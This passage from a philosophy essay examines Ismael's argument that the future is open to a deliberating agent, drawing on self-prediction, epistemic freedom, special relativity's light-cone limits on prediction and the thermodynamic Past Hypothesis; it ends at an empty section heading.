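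Ismael's reply shows that Adlam's rule isn't a law of logic, but it doesn't make the alternative attractive, because Ismael herself took the need for endless accidents as a sign that something was wrong with the oracle. In practice the two mostly agree. Ismael holds that classical mechanics satisfies the rule because it doesn't allow embedded oracles, and she welcomes Adlam's use of the rule to explain how multiple agents come to share one direction of time.

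### Whether more computing power would help

Seth Lloyd, a physicist who works on quantum computing, explains our sense of freedom by the limits of computation. As Ismael reports his argument, a person is a computer trying to predict its own decision. Turing's theorem implies that she has no general method for telling whether she will reach a decision, and she generally can't find out what she will decide without doing at least as much work as deciding would take. Deliberating is therefore the easiest way for her to find out, and the only sure way.

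Ismael calls this "a rather peculiar argument". Neither a faster method of prediction nor a solution to Turing's problem would remove the patient's ability to defy a prediction she hears. The box with two lights supports Ismael's point, since its behavior is extremely easy to compute, yet any prediction revealed to it will be wrong.

Turing's theorem also fits most decisions poorly. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, but this doesn't make any particular program unpredictable. If the surgeon needs an answer by Tuesday, everyone knows the patient's deliberation will end by then.

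Lloyd's second point also applies to people who wouldn't defy a prediction. Suppose the patient would choose the operation whatever anybody predicted. A prediction that she'll choose it would then come true even if she heard it, so negative interference can't stop her from knowing her choice in advance. If she doesn't know it, that's probably because she hasn't finished weighing the options, which is close to what Lloyd says. Ismael agrees with Rovelli that the openness of the future doesn't depend on paradoxical cases, and accepts that she can predict herself if she chooses to do what she predicts. For decisions like the patient's, Ismael's argument has to rest on the self-fulfilling character of choice.

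Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023) offer their own computational argument in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*. A finite machine that predicted itself in complete detail would need to contain a model of itself and the processing power to run it. The model would have to represent these additions too, since they would be part of the machine, and so on without end. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller conclude that the quickest way for the machine to predict what it will do is to do it.

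Some of this depends on the words "complete detail". A machine with ten bits of memory can be in 1,024 states, and a six-bit model inside it can be in only 64, so the model can't distinguish all the machine's states. But a machine can contain a description of its own program without an endless regress, as in programs that print their own code. A model can also leave out nearly everything and still correctly predict one yes-or-no decision.

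Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that rough self-prediction is common. They describe Pippa, an academic in Michigan who is considering a job in Hong Kong. Her friend Janet is sure that she will stay, and Pippa realises that she thinks so too, given what she knows about her own psychology. She then goes back to deliberating and eventually decides to stay. On their account, one process in Pippa's mind predicts what another will decide, and the prediction has no effect on the deliberation.

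They say that when the prediction can affect the deliberation, the predicting process must also predict itself, which restarts the regress. This is too pessimistic. The pollster found the 50 per cent forecast without a complete model of her own mind. She needed only an idea of how voters would react to each number she might publish. Similarly, Pippa could correctly predict that she will stay, even if she takes the prediction into account, as long as it doesn't tempt her to prove herself wrong.

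## What a deliberating agent can believe about its own choice

Like most people facing a serious decision, Pippa doesn't want to prove a prediction wrong. If the future is open for these people too, there must be a reason other than that they would defy any forecast they heard. Ismael offers one that applies to cooperative and contrary people alike. She thinks people can't be mistaken about what they decide, because their answer to the question of what they decide is the decision.

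### Answers that make themselves true

In her 2019 paper, Ismael grants that people don't always do what they decide to do, but points out that they always decide what they decide. Suppose the patient with the chronic condition asks herself what she will decide about the operation. Whether she settles on having it or refusing it, she will be right about what she has decided, so she can't choose between the answers by asking which is true. She can instead ask which future she wants. Her friend needs evidence to answer the same question about her decision and may get it wrong. Because the patient's decision affects what happens, it also gives her new information about the future, information she created rather than discovered.

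This works only for an answer that settles the matter. At two in the morning the patient may guess that she will refuse, and be wrong. The words "I'm going to refuse" could express either the guess or the decision. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe asked how a forecast such as "I'm going to be sick" differs from an intention such as "I'm going to go for a walk". Ismael answers that an intention affirms itself and helps to bring about what it predicts. She admits in a footnote that the sickness example isn't perfect, because the thought of being sick can make a person sick, and suggests "I'm going to get old" as a better forecast.

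A queasy traveller's belief that he will be sick may make itself true, but he hasn't decided anything. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) gives a similar example, a coin with a sentence printed on each side stating that its side has landed face up. Whichever sentence we see is true because of how the coin fell, yet we can have evidence beforehand about how it will land. So a statement can make itself true and still be easy to predict.

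A decision also has to come from weighing the options. Once we learn that the coin is weighted, we know all we need to about the toss, but a patient who learns that people with her temperament usually refuse the operation still has to work out whether it is worth the risk.

### Decide first, then predict

Ismael recommends that an agent who wants to predict her own future first decide what to do, treating her decision as free to vary, and then expect whatever is likely given that decision. If she decides to raise her right hand in a second's time, she very likely will. A decision about how much to exercise this month is a less reliable guide to what she will do, and no decision of hers affects whether the sun rises.

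The exercise example also shows why this recipe is too simple. Suppose that exercising five days a week would do someone 10 units of good and three days a week would do her 7, while abandoning either plan would do her none. She has a 0.2 chance of keeping to the five-day plan and a 0.8 chance of keeping to the three-day plan. The expected benefits are

five days: 0.2 × 10 = 2

three days: 0.8 × 7 = 5.6

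So she should decide on three days, although five would be better if she could manage it. She has used evidence about her weak will to work out what each plan would lead to. But evidence about which plan she will choose is no use to her here. Having chosen the five-day plan every January for ten years isn't a reason to choose it again. This seems to be what Ismael means by saying that decisions "feed into prediction, without being constrained by it".

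### Ramsey and Velleman

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made the same distinction in 1929. When we ask what will happen if we do a certain thing, he wrote, we aren't trying to discover whether we will do it, because that is "within our power to make true or false". In a passage that Price quotes, Ramsey calls his present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". An observer may treat the action as an event to explain or predict, while the person choosing it starts from the action and traces what would follow.

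Ramsey restricted this to present choices. He thought a person could wonder about her own future conduct, and ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by separating herself from her future self.

David Velleman introduced the term "epistemic freedom" in a 1989 paper for an agent's licence to believe any of several things about her own choice, because whichever she settles on will be true. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman takes an intention to be a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. The patient can therefore be able to say correctly that she will have the operation, and equally able to say correctly that she won't. Velleman thought that people confuse this freedom in what they may say about the future with the future being undetermined by the present.

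There is more than one kind of epistemic freedom. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes says that accounts of epistemic freedom have the advantage of explaining apparent freedom through ordinary beliefs, which are less mysterious. She lists several uses for these accounts, including Ismael's attempt to explain why the future seems open and Velleman's attempt to explain how we know what we are doing. Isaac Levi, a philosopher of decision theory, relied on a weaker condition than Velleman's licence, which is that an agent's beliefs must not already rule out any of the options she is choosing between.

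Velleman's licence is also weaker than it sounds. The patient would be right whether she settled on refusing or agreeing, but under determinism only one of these is compatible with the exact past, and the licence doesn't give her the power to bring about the other. Velleman can accept this because he is explaining why people feel that their future is undetermined. Ismael wants more than an explanation of a feeling, so she has to combine the licence with the claim that the decision affects what happens.

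### Betting on yourself

The patient's friend put the chance that the patient would choose the operation at 0.7. Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", which would mean that the patient cannot assign a probability to her own choice while she is deliberating. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd for a person to have subjective probabilities for things under his control. Hájek quotes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and says that he does not find it absurd.

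Wlodek Rabinowicz, another critic of the ban, distinguished two versions of it. On the weak version, a person choosing between options can't give any of them a probability of exactly 0 or 1. On the strong version, she can't give them probabilities at all. Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that even the weak version claimed too much. The main dispute is about the strong version.

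One argument for it starts from Ramsey's way of measuring belief. If someone will pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, she thinks rain has a probability of 0.7. Now suppose she is choosing between red and white wine (Hájek's example), and red is worth $2 more to her. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders white. If she buys it and orders white, she gains $10 but loses the $2 of extra enjoyment and the price of the ticket, so she should pay anything up to $8. The results for different prizes are as follows.

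| Prize | Most she would pay for a ticket on rain | Most she would pay for a ticket on white | Apparent probability of white |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.70 | $0 | 0 |
| $10 | $7 | $8 | 0.80 |
| $100 | $70 | $98 | 0.98 |

The tickets on rain all give the same probability. The tickets on white give three different ones, because a big enough prize gives her a reason to order white. A $10 ticket on red would be worth $10 to her, since she would order red anyway. The apparent probabilities of red and white would then add up to 1.8. These prices measure how much she prefers red, not how likely she thinks she is to order it. As Liu and Price put it, a bet on one's own act adds a reward to the act.

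The argument shows that bets can't measure such a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief doesn't exist. Rabinowicz replied that the link between probabilities and betting must be looser than Ramsey's method suggests. Hájek gives the example of falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake. The bet would spoil the measurement, but he was still confident before it was offered. Betting is even worse at measuring beliefs about choices. If she can order whatever wine she likes, even a one-cent ticket gives a probability of 0 or 1, but this doesn't show that she has no belief about what she will order.

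### Whether such probabilities would be any use

Spohn also saw no reason for a theory of decision to include the probability that a person will choose a given option. To choose well, she has to know what each option would lead to and how much she would like it, and the probability that she will choose it doesn't enter the calculation. James Joyce, a decision theorist who rejects the ban, agrees about the calculation. He says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

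But probabilities have uses besides choosing. Hájek imagines deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if, and only if, he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either, although he isn't deciding whether she worries. The ban would also make probabilities disappear when a person starts deliberating and come back when she stops, even though she had learned nothing. Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation also relies on these probabilities. An agent starts with a probability for each option, raises the probabilities of those that look better than her current mixture, and repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing.

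Levi also argued that if an agent assigned probabilities to her own options, the rules of rational choice would be redundant. She would have to be certain that she would choose rationally, so she would regard only the best options as possible, and there would be no worse ones for the rules to exclude. Hájek answers that rational people may doubt their own rationality, and that even someone who is sure of choosing the best option may need time to work out which it is; an agent who saw it at once wouldn't deliberate.

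These replies seem right to me as far as the strong ban goes.

 They leave room for a more modest idea, which Joyce himself accepts.

### Evidence the agent may ignore

On Joyce's account, the patient's confidence that she will choose to have the operation rises and falls as she finds reasons for and against it. It might start at 0.5, rise to 0.8 when she reads about the success rate, and reach 1 when she makes up her mind. Forming a belief about the weather this way would be wishful thinking, but Joyce defends it for beliefs about one's own decisions because they are self-fulfilling, so the patient's growing confidence is itself evidence of what she will decide.

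In 2007 Joyce called the principle behind this the evidential autonomy thesis. It holds that a rational agent who is deliberating may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. Like Ramsey, he applied it only to choices the agent is making now, not to later ones.

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and the supporters of the ban disagree mainly about words. Ramsey reserved "belief" for states that respond to evidence, so for him the patient forms an intention first and only then believes that she will have the operation. Joyce counts the belief as part of the intention. Both accept that the patient doesn't decide by collecting evidence about what she will decide. Ismael sided with Joyce in her 2012 chapter, where she counts people's awareness of their own intentions as knowledge, though of a "degenerate" kind because it is self-fulfilling.

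Liu and Price also show that whether an agent has probabilities for its own options while it deliberates can depend on what we count as the agent. They imagine a man whose phone assistant, Siri, predicts his choices from his purchases and dinner reservations. If we count the man and the phone as one agent, that agent has such probabilities, but the man alone may not.

They use what Richard Moran calls transparency to explain why evidential autonomy holds. If somebody asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. Similarly, if somebody asks the patient what she is going to do about the operation, she normally considers the risks and benefits. She could study her past behaviour instead, but then she would be predicting her choice rather than deliberating. The coin lacked this kind of transparency because it has no reasons to consider.

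Autonomy needs a qualification, because evidence about what an agent is likely to do can help her decide when it is also evidence about what is worth doing. If the patient notices that she has turned down the operation three times, she may suspect that she had a good reason and has forgotten it. Her refusals help her decide only as evidence about whether the operation is worth having, and once she has found the forgotten reason she can weigh it directly.

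Ismael's argument needs evidential autonomy but not the strong ban. The argument requires that no probability the patient assigns to her own choice, however well supported, can take the place of making that choice. The ban would be awkward for Ismael, since she says in her 2025 reply that she can predict herself "in all kinds of ways", and it would also make the open future depend on how we define belief.

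### What a determinist can take for granted

A remaining question is whether someone who believes in determinism can deliberate without contradicting herself. Richard Taylor argued that a person can deliberate only if she assumes that nothing has yet determined her choice. Van Inwagen wrote that anyone who rejects free will contradicts her own view with every deliberate word and act.

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, argues that deliberators assume less than this. His example is a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. The hiker assumes that he would take each path if and only if he chose it. He also assumes that nothing he believes settles which one he will take. When a companion asks whether anything will cause him to go one way, he answers that, as far as he can tell, it is up to him.

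A determinist can make both assumptions. She believes that something already determines which path she will take, but she doesn't believe that it is the left path or that it is the right. Kapitan suggests that philosophers have confused not believing that one's choice is determined with believing that it is not determined. The hiker only needs to lack the belief that she is determined to take a particular path.

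This keeps Ismael's deliberator consistent but gives her only a weak kind of openness. An option is open for the hiker because his beliefs don't rule it out, so a well-informed companion could close it by telling him enough. For Ismael, the companion's prediction would only give the hiker something else to consider. The difference matters most when a deliberator already has a good idea of what she will do.

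### Pippa's two opinions

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller use the example of Pippa to show how common such cases are. Pippa was taking a break from reading a lot of information about two jobs when she found herself predicting that she would stay in Michigan, and she wondered why she was taking so much trouble over the decision.

A self-prediction is coupled if it can affect the decision it is about, and uncoupled if it can't. Pippa's is uncoupled because, in Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's crude description, one module makes the prediction and a separate one deliberates. The prediction therefore interferes with her decision no more than her friend Janet's silent guess does. An uncoupled prediction can still be useful in making other decisions. For example, someone who thinks she ought to leave a country but expects to end up staying would be wise to pay for an expensive visa.

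Braddon-Mitchell and Miller then ask how far it is true that nobody can predict her own decision while taking the point of view of an agent. If each person were so unified that every process in her mind affected every other, she would have to take that point of view as a whole, and reliable self-prediction would be impossible. They doubt that people are this unified. If people aren't, then modules within the mind deliberate, and a module's failure to predict itself doesn't stop the rest of the mind from predicting it. Pippa can look at her own deliberation as she would at any other natural process. They conclude that it isn't obvious why her future should seem open to her in a way her past doesn't.

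Ismael replies that she can choose to act on any information she has, "including any attempt to predict what I will do". So Pippa's prediction stays uncoupled only as long as she doesn't use it in deciding. She had the thought consciously, over tea, and she can take it back to her desk and decide to surprise everyone. What she does determines whether the prediction is correct.

This is a good answer to the claim about modules. If the predicting module's output reaches Pippa, she can use it. If it never does, the prediction is as hidden from her as Janet's, and neither counts as Pippa knowing her own future. Ismael also welcomes Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's suggestion that psychologists could test whether people who can dispassionately watch their own deliberations experience time differently.

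### Being able to defy a prediction and having no reason to

The reply is less convincing as an account of openness. If Pippa took the prediction back to her desk, she would still stay, because she wouldn't give up the job she prefers just to prove it wrong. Saying that she could defy the prediction means that she would go to Hong Kong if she chose to. An incompatibilist will ask whether she could choose to, and the ability to defy predictions doesn't settle that.

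In another of Kapitan's examples, Nadia walks into an ice cream shop. She believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but she dislikes the taste, knows that it would give her a horrible rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is no longer an open option for her. Yet if somebody announced that she wouldn't have chocolate, she could buy a chocolate cone and prove them wrong, in the same sense that Pippa could go to Hong Kong. If this ability were enough to make the future open, Nadia's choice would be as open as Pippa's.

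Unlike Nadia, Pippa is still weighing her options. If the university in Hong Kong raised its offer by $10,000, or she found something alarming in her papers about Michigan, she might go to Hong Kong. A prediction is one more thing she can take into account, usually a less important one than the salary. Her ability to defy predictions is therefore a special case of her ability to respond to reasons, and her future is open because she is still weighing those reasons.

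This also explains why Pippa can't let the prediction decide for her. The prediction was about how her deliberation would end. If she put her papers away because she was sure to stay, she would either have decided to stay or still be undecided. If she were still undecided, waiting wouldn't help, because Ismael notes that without a decision "there is nothing to see".

Ismael can therefore still claim that openness isn't simply ignorance, because Pippa knows almost as much about her decision as anyone could and still has to make it. But it is harder to claim that a deliberator has nothing to find out about her choice before she makes it, because Pippa found out, with fair confidence, that she would stay.

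## What a part of the world can know about the whole

Pippa was fairly confident that she would stay in Michigan. Laplace's intellect would have known for certain whether she would, and if the world contained a natural oracle that could predict every future event, Pippa could have asked it. Ismael argues that determinism doesn't make such an oracle possible. The laws and the complete state of the world fix the future, but no part of the world could learn the complete state. She also makes the stronger claim that the facts an oracle would lack are not yet settled from its position within the world.

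### And nothing else

The calculation of where a gliding puck would be in five seconds assumed that nothing would touch it. We could try to replace this assumption by listing every object within a kilometre and checking that none will hit the puck. But a stone from just outside that distance could still arrive in time if it travelled at a little over 200 metres per second. If we extended the list to a thousand kilometres, a stone travelling at a little over 200 kilometres per second could do the same. Newton's physics sets no upper limit on speed, so however far the list extends, a fast enough stone from beyond it could still hit the puck within the five seconds.

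Ismael extends the point to any collection of past events, even everything that has happened up to now. For any event a fraction of a second later, Newton's equations have one solution in which it follows and another in which it doesn't, because we can always add bodies that change the forces. To fix the later event, we have to say that the collection includes everything there is. In the 2023 chapter *Rethinking Time and Determinism*, Ismael notes that philosophers call this a totality fact. An observer can't learn such a fact by finding more things, just as collecting stones forever would never show that there are no more stones.

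The argument works best for short-range forces. A distant body's gravity would usually have disturbed the recorded motions already, so a perfect record of the past might reveal the body. But no observer has a perfect record, so this doesn't help anyone trying to predict the future.

Everyday causes also don't guarantee their effects. Turning a key, for example, doesn't always start a car. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the start of a football game on television is normally enough to send Ted to the fridge for a beer, but guaranteeing that he goes would require ruling out everything that could stop him, which might include his deciding not to go.

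None of this removes the threat people find in determinism. If a list of past events is complete, then the list, its completeness and the laws entail what the patient will decide about her operation, even if nobody can establish that the list is complete. She can't change whether the list is complete either. Ismael therefore calls the Newtonian case ambiguous. In her 2025 reply, she accepts that if the past is fixed and Newton's laws are deterministic, the future can be open only in the sense that we don't know it, so she needs relativity to argue for any stronger kind of openness.

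### A quarter of the data

According to special relativity, nothing travels faster than light. For any point in space and time, this limit sorts all other events into three regions. The past light cone contains every event from which a signal could have reached the point, and the future light cone contains every event that a signal from the point could reach. The rest are in the absolute elsewhere, and can neither affect the point nor be affected by it. The Sun is about eight light-minutes away, so whatever happened there in the last eight minutes is in our absolute elsewhere, and we can't yet know about it or do anything now to change it.

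The speed limit solves one of Newton's problems because it restricts which past events can matter. To determine an event one year from now, we need data from ten years ago on everything within 11 light-years of where it will happen. Anything farther away could not affect it in time. But an observer at that place today can have received ten-year-old data from at most 10 light-years away.

The volume of a ball grows with the cube of its radius. If the data are D years old and the event is T years ahead, the missing share is

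1 − (D / (D + T))³.

With D = 10 and T = 1, this is 1 − 1,000/1,331, or about 25 per cent. For an event one year ahead, data of different ages give these results:

| Age of the data | Radius needed (light-years) | Radius available (light-years) | Share missing | Volume missing (cubic light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1 | 87.5% | 29 |
| 10 years | 11 | 10 | 24.9% | 1,390 |
| 100 years | 101 | 100 | 2.9% | 127,000 |
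| 1,000 years | 1,001 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 12.6 million |

Older data reduce the missing share but increase the missing volume, which is always a shell one light-year thick. Light from the shell's outer edge arrives at the moment of the event, too late to use in a prediction. The same is true for shorter intervals, so to fix an event one second ahead, we would need data from a shell one light-second thick. In "The Open Universe", Ismael concludes that even an agent who knew every microscopic detail of her past light cone would have many possible futures consistent with the laws.

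Braddon-Mitchell and Miller illustrate the point with Larry Niven's 1966 story "At the Core". Its hero, who has access to faster-than-light alien ships, discovers that the centre of the galaxy has exploded and that a wave of deadly radiation is heading for Earth. The sky over Earth will look normal until the radiation arrives, because no warning can travel faster than the radiation.

Others have used this limit in the debate about free will. In the manipulation argument, a manipulator arranges things long before a person is born so that she will one day perform a certain act. Incompatibilists argue that she doesn't act freely, and that people are no freer under ordinary determinism. *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* replies that the manipulator would need perfect prediction, which a "light-cone limit" rules out in our world. This restricts what a manipulator could guarantee, but it is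 less reassuring to somebody who worries about being determined when nobody planned it.

### Three versions of determinism

The 2019 paper separates three theses that people often run together:

- Local microdeterminism: what an open system does depends only on its initial state and the influences that reach it from outside.
- Causal determinism: earlier events necessitate every event.
- Laplacean determinism: the state of the world along any complete slice across space fixes the entire future of the universe.

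Local microdeterminism implies Laplacean determinism because there is nothing outside the universe to influence it, so the outcome can depend only on the universe's initial state. Ismael compares this to the conservation of energy. If no system can gain energy without taking it from another, the total energy of the universe can't change, even though nothing keeps track of the total.

She holds that neither thesis implies causal determinism. Both theses are true in Newtonian mechanics and in special-relativistic electromagnetism, but she thinks causal determinism is false in those theories.

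Read literally, though, Ismael's definition of causal determinism seems to be satisfied in special relativity. Every event in the 11-light-year ball comes before the event it helps to fix, and all observers agree on this order because a signal could travel from one to the other. As Ismael says, the events in the ball, together with the laws, necessitate the later one. A more demanding thesis does fail, namely that there is a single point before the event whose past contains everything needed to fix it. To rule out an oracle, she needs this second thesis to fail, because an oracle has to make its prediction from a particular place.

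### Whether the missing facts are "already" there

In relativity, events in the absolute elsewhere have no definite place before or after the here and now. Ismael therefore rejects the idea that the events in the missing shell have already happened and that we are just waiting for the news.

Suppose that, according to people on Earth, a star 10.5 light-years away exploded ten years ago. Its light will reach Earth in six months. A traveller now passes Earth at 96 per cent of the speed of light, moving directly away from the star. By her reckoning, the explosion will happen in a little over three months. Neither side is mistaken, and relativity gives no reason to prefer either answer. Both agree that the star explodes before its light reaches Earth.

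On Ismael's view, "already" can only mean "in the past light cone of here and now". An explosion, for example, enters our past when its light can reach us. Our past therefore grows outward in space as time goes on. She suggests that relativity "temporalizes space", whereas people usually describe it as making time like space.

Others have used the same physics to reach the opposite conclusion. According to The Information Philosopher's *C. W. Rietdijk*, Rietdijk published what he called a rigorous proof of determinism from special relativity in 1966. Roughly, an event still in my future may already have happened in the reference frame of a distant observer who exists now, so it must be settled. Savitt finds the same core argument in Hilary Putnam, Nicholas Maxwell and Roger Penrose, and lists Howard Stein among its opponents. The argument assumes that the distant observer's "now" also counts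 for me. Ismael would say that relativity rules out this kind of shared present.

Ismael's own explanations of "fixed" also conflict. In 2019 she explained it both as lying in the causal past and as being impervious to action, but the exploding star is impervious to our actions and is not in our causal past. The 2023 chapter gives such events the same status as future ones and says that both are open because of "their connection to action", but nothing the patient does tonight is connected to the explosion. In the 2025 reply, Ismael says instead that events in the absolute elsewhere belong neither with the fixed past nor with the open future.

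This description is better, but it weakens the claim. If "already" doesn't apply to the explosion, "not yet" doesn't either. Someone moved by the consequence argument can therefore drop both words and say that events the patient can't affect, together with the laws, entail what she does.

Ismael considers an objection of this kind, that the worry "was really about control" and the past merely stood for whatever we can't control. She answers that outside influences don't fix an action by themselves. The action also depends on the state of the agent's brain, and the agent's deliberation regulates how those influences affect it. Ismael accepts that we then have to ask how the brain came to be in that state, and calls her chapter a ground-clearing exercise, not a solution to the problem of free will.

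### Looking back from an eightieth birthday

People can gather the missing data only afterward. Ismael imagines looking back from her eightieth birthday. Her past light cone on that day includes everything that was within 80 light-years when she was born. Those events are enough to fix every outside influence on her life up to that birthday, so her life will look to her as if it could not have gone any other way.

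Rovelli thinks physicists are bothered mainly by the fact that the complete data about a region, even if someone collects them much later, are incompatible with any other course of events in the part of the future that they determine, and less by what anybody can know at a given time. An argument about what information is available earlier doesn't address their main worry.

Ismael agrees that the later data fix everything she ever did, and admits that this seems upsetting. But she says we could conclude that her choices were never open only if we thought those events were already on their way while she was deciding, and in relativity that "already" has no meaning. She calls what remains "a puzzling fact" and attributes it to the "perverse logic of relativity".

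Ismael's reply rules out one way of describing the puzzle, but Rovelli's version doesn't depend on the word "already", because it concerns which events can occur together, whatever their order. A fuller answer would have to use the idea that if the patient had chosen differently, the data would have been different too. In Newton's world, a different choice would have required a different past, but in special relativity the difference could be entirely in the missing shell, so everything that had reached the patient a moment before she decided could have been exactly the same.

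Ismael believes that this satisfies a strict requirement for freedom, on which a person can do something only if she does it in some possible world with the same past and the same laws. But a second before the patient decides, her past light cone leaves the decision open only because something from outside the cone might still reach her. If everything that arrives in that second is the same, so is the decision. The extra possibilities come from outside interruptions, which aren't what people usually mean when they say they could have chosen otherwise.

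### Starlight and ordinary choices

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept the physics but doubt that it explains why the future seems open to us. Nobody has ever been able to collect all the microscopic data even from their immediate surroundings, or to do the calculations, and our ancestors certainly couldn't when our experience of time evolved. If the future seems open because we can't predict it, then being unable to predict it in practice is enough, and adding that prediction was also impossible in principle explains nothing more.

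They are right about the explanation of experience, and Rovelli also finds the relativity argument redundant as an account of why we can't predict. Ismael replies that she only wanted to answer people who say that the past fixes the future by law and that we don't know enough to see how. A fact that plays no part in our experience could still show them to be wrong.

Even so, the missing events seem to matter very little to most choices. Light from far away did change what Mary did when the bright star kept her outside. A month earlier, nothing in her past light cone guaranteed that the light would arrive, but anyone who had seen the star on previous nights would have confidently expected to see it again. The patient's decision depends on her temperament, her doctor's advice and her fear of surgery, nearly all of which is in her past light cone by the evening before. Tiny differences in the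 light and gravity reaching her from deep space could perhaps grow through chaotic processes until they affected her, but we have no reason to think that they usually decide whether people have operations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary world in which a few particles appear from nowhere once every thousand years, somewhere in a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is strictly false there, but the world is close enough to deterministic that our concerns about free action are unchanged. Similarly, a past that almost settles what the patient will do is nearly as worrying as one that settles it completely.

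Rovelli adds that the puzzle would return inside a perfectly isolated box. Suppose the patient spends the night in a sealed room three metres across. Light crosses the room in about ten nanoseconds, so her past light cone soon includes everything that was in the room a moment earlier. If nothing can get in, those contents fix what she will decide. One could object that no real walls are perfect, and that nobody inside could establish that they would hold. But it would be strange if closing the door made her choice less open, since she would have just as much to think about and could still defy any prediction she heard.

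Under relativity, the same openness applies to things that don't make choices. Ismael's examples include frogs, flowers, mountains and drainage systems, all of which respond to influences that their own pasts don't determine. This is a good reason to keep the relativity argument separate from her account of decisions. The argument shows that no perfect predictor could exist anywhere in space and time, but not that the patient has any special part in settling what happens.

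### A world in four dimensions

Relativity describes the world as a four-dimensional whole that includes events at all times. Ismael thinks that the many people who conclude from this that the future is already there are imagining history as a map and themselves as looking down at it. The map shows an operation only on the day it happens, not as something that already exists today. There is no place outside time from which somebody could see it in advance.

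But the map doesn't show any openness either. Ismael claims openness only from the perspective of someone inside the world. The physicist Lee Smolin wants the universe itself to have an open future, and Ismael notes that he is willing to give up both determinism and relativity's ban on a preferred "now" to get it. She keeps both, so she can't offer that kind of openness.

The openness Ismael can offer is still more than a matter of opinion. Whether the past light cone of a given point fixes a given event is a matter of physics, and observers anywhere can agree on the answer. Similarly, whether one town is upstream of another has an objective answer, although no town is simply "upstream". In this sense, the future can be open relative to the patient tonight, even though the history of the world includes only one decision.

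### Curved space and quantum theory

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows spacetime to curve and to have many overall shapes. In some of them, no slice across space fixes everything else, so even Laplacean determinism fails. In others, an observer may be able to learn more than in flat spacetime. Manchak proved that one can predict one's own future only in a closed universe, in which space is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a sphere (*Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*, 2008). In such a universe, a past light cone may eventually include all of space.

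The observer would still have to know that her universe was closed. *Notes on Observational Indistinguishability* describes another theorem of Manchak's, according to which no number of observations is enough to determine which spacetime we are in, provided that it contains no paths leading back into their own past. Ismael uses this result to argue that the past of any event remains compatible with many futures. This is much the same problem as the totality fact in Newton's physics, except that the unknown here is the shape of the universe rather than the missing stones.

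McCoy (2017), in *Prediction in general relativity*, objects that such arguments rely on an implausible idea of prediction. The objection seems right about ordinary science. Astronomers predict eclipses without ruling out every other possible shape of the universe, and they have good reasons to expect that unseen regions resemble the ones they can see. A natural oracle has to meet a higher standard, because a single unexpected influence could make one of its predictions false.

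Ismael sets quantum theory aside because people are probably too big, too warm and too slow for quantum effects to show up in their behaviour. If quantum events are truly random, even an event's entire past light cone doesn't determine it, and no oracle could predict everything. Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, is a harder case for her. It allows what happens in one place to depend instantly on what happens far away, though nobody can use this to send a signal. The usual versions also add a single correct way of dividing spacetime into moments, which no experiment can detect. In such a world, an oracle still couldn't collect the data it needed, but there would be a fact about whether the distant star had already exploded.

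## Why the future is open and the past is not

Deterministic laws connect the patient's thoughts tonight with yesterday's events as strictly as with tomorrow's. If her indecision leaves the future open, we need to explain why it doesn't leave the past open too. Ismael accepts that neither self-reference nor Newton's laws can explain the difference, because neither has a direction in time. She finds the direction in thermodynamics: entropy was very low in the distant past and has been rising ever since.

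### Three assumptions about physics

Ismael takes her physics from the philosopher David Albert's book *Time and Chance* (2000). His account depends on the difference between a macrostate, such as the visible shape of some sand, and a microstate, the exact position and velocity of every particle. A vast number of microstates fit any macrostate. Albert makes three assumptions:

1. **The dynamical laws.** These are Newton's laws, which work equally well in both directions of time.
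2. **The Statistical Postulate.** Imagine a space with six dimensions for each particle, three for position and three for momentum, so that every point represents one microstate. A macrostate fills a region of this space. The probability that the actual microstate is in some part of the region equals that part's share of the volume.
3. **The Past Hypothesis.** The universe began in a state of very low entropy.

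Entropy rises with the size of a macrostate's region. Suppose a box contains 100 gas particles, and we record only which half each one is in. There is one way for them all to be on the left, but about 10²⁹ ways for 50 to be on each side. In about 96 per cent of all arrangements, between 40 and 60 particles are on the left. A gas that starts with 80 on the left will therefore almost certainly even out.

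But the same reasoning also applies to the past. For every microstate of the lopsided gas, there is another with the same positions but opposite velocities, which goes through the same history in reverse. So if nearly all the microstates lead to a more even gas in a minute, nearly all of them also came from a more even gas a minute ago. From the laws and the Statistical Postulate alone, we should conclude that the gas had just bunched up by chance, and that a footprint on a beach formed when loose sand happened to fall into the shape of a foot.

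The Past Hypothesis blocks this conclusion by excluding every history that didn't begin with low entropy. Among the remaining histories, it is far more likely that somebody walked across the beach than that the footprint formed by itself, so the footprint is a record of the walk. Albert makes no matching assumption about the end of the universe, so nothing in the present records the future the way tracks in the snow record a skier's path. We mostly know generalities about the future, such as that cream will disperse in coffee and that people will age.

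Rovelli adds that low entropy in the past makes traces possible but doesn't guarantee many of them. Traces are common only if many systems are nearly isolated and take a long time to reach equilibrium. A foot makes a dent in water as well as in wet sand, but the water closes over it at once. Ismael agrees that the Past Hypothesis isn't enough by itself. Some philosophers reject the hypothesis; John Earman called it "not even false" in the title of a 2006 paper. Ismael says she needs only the result that we can infer past events from their records, which any adequate account must deliver.

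### A walk on the beach

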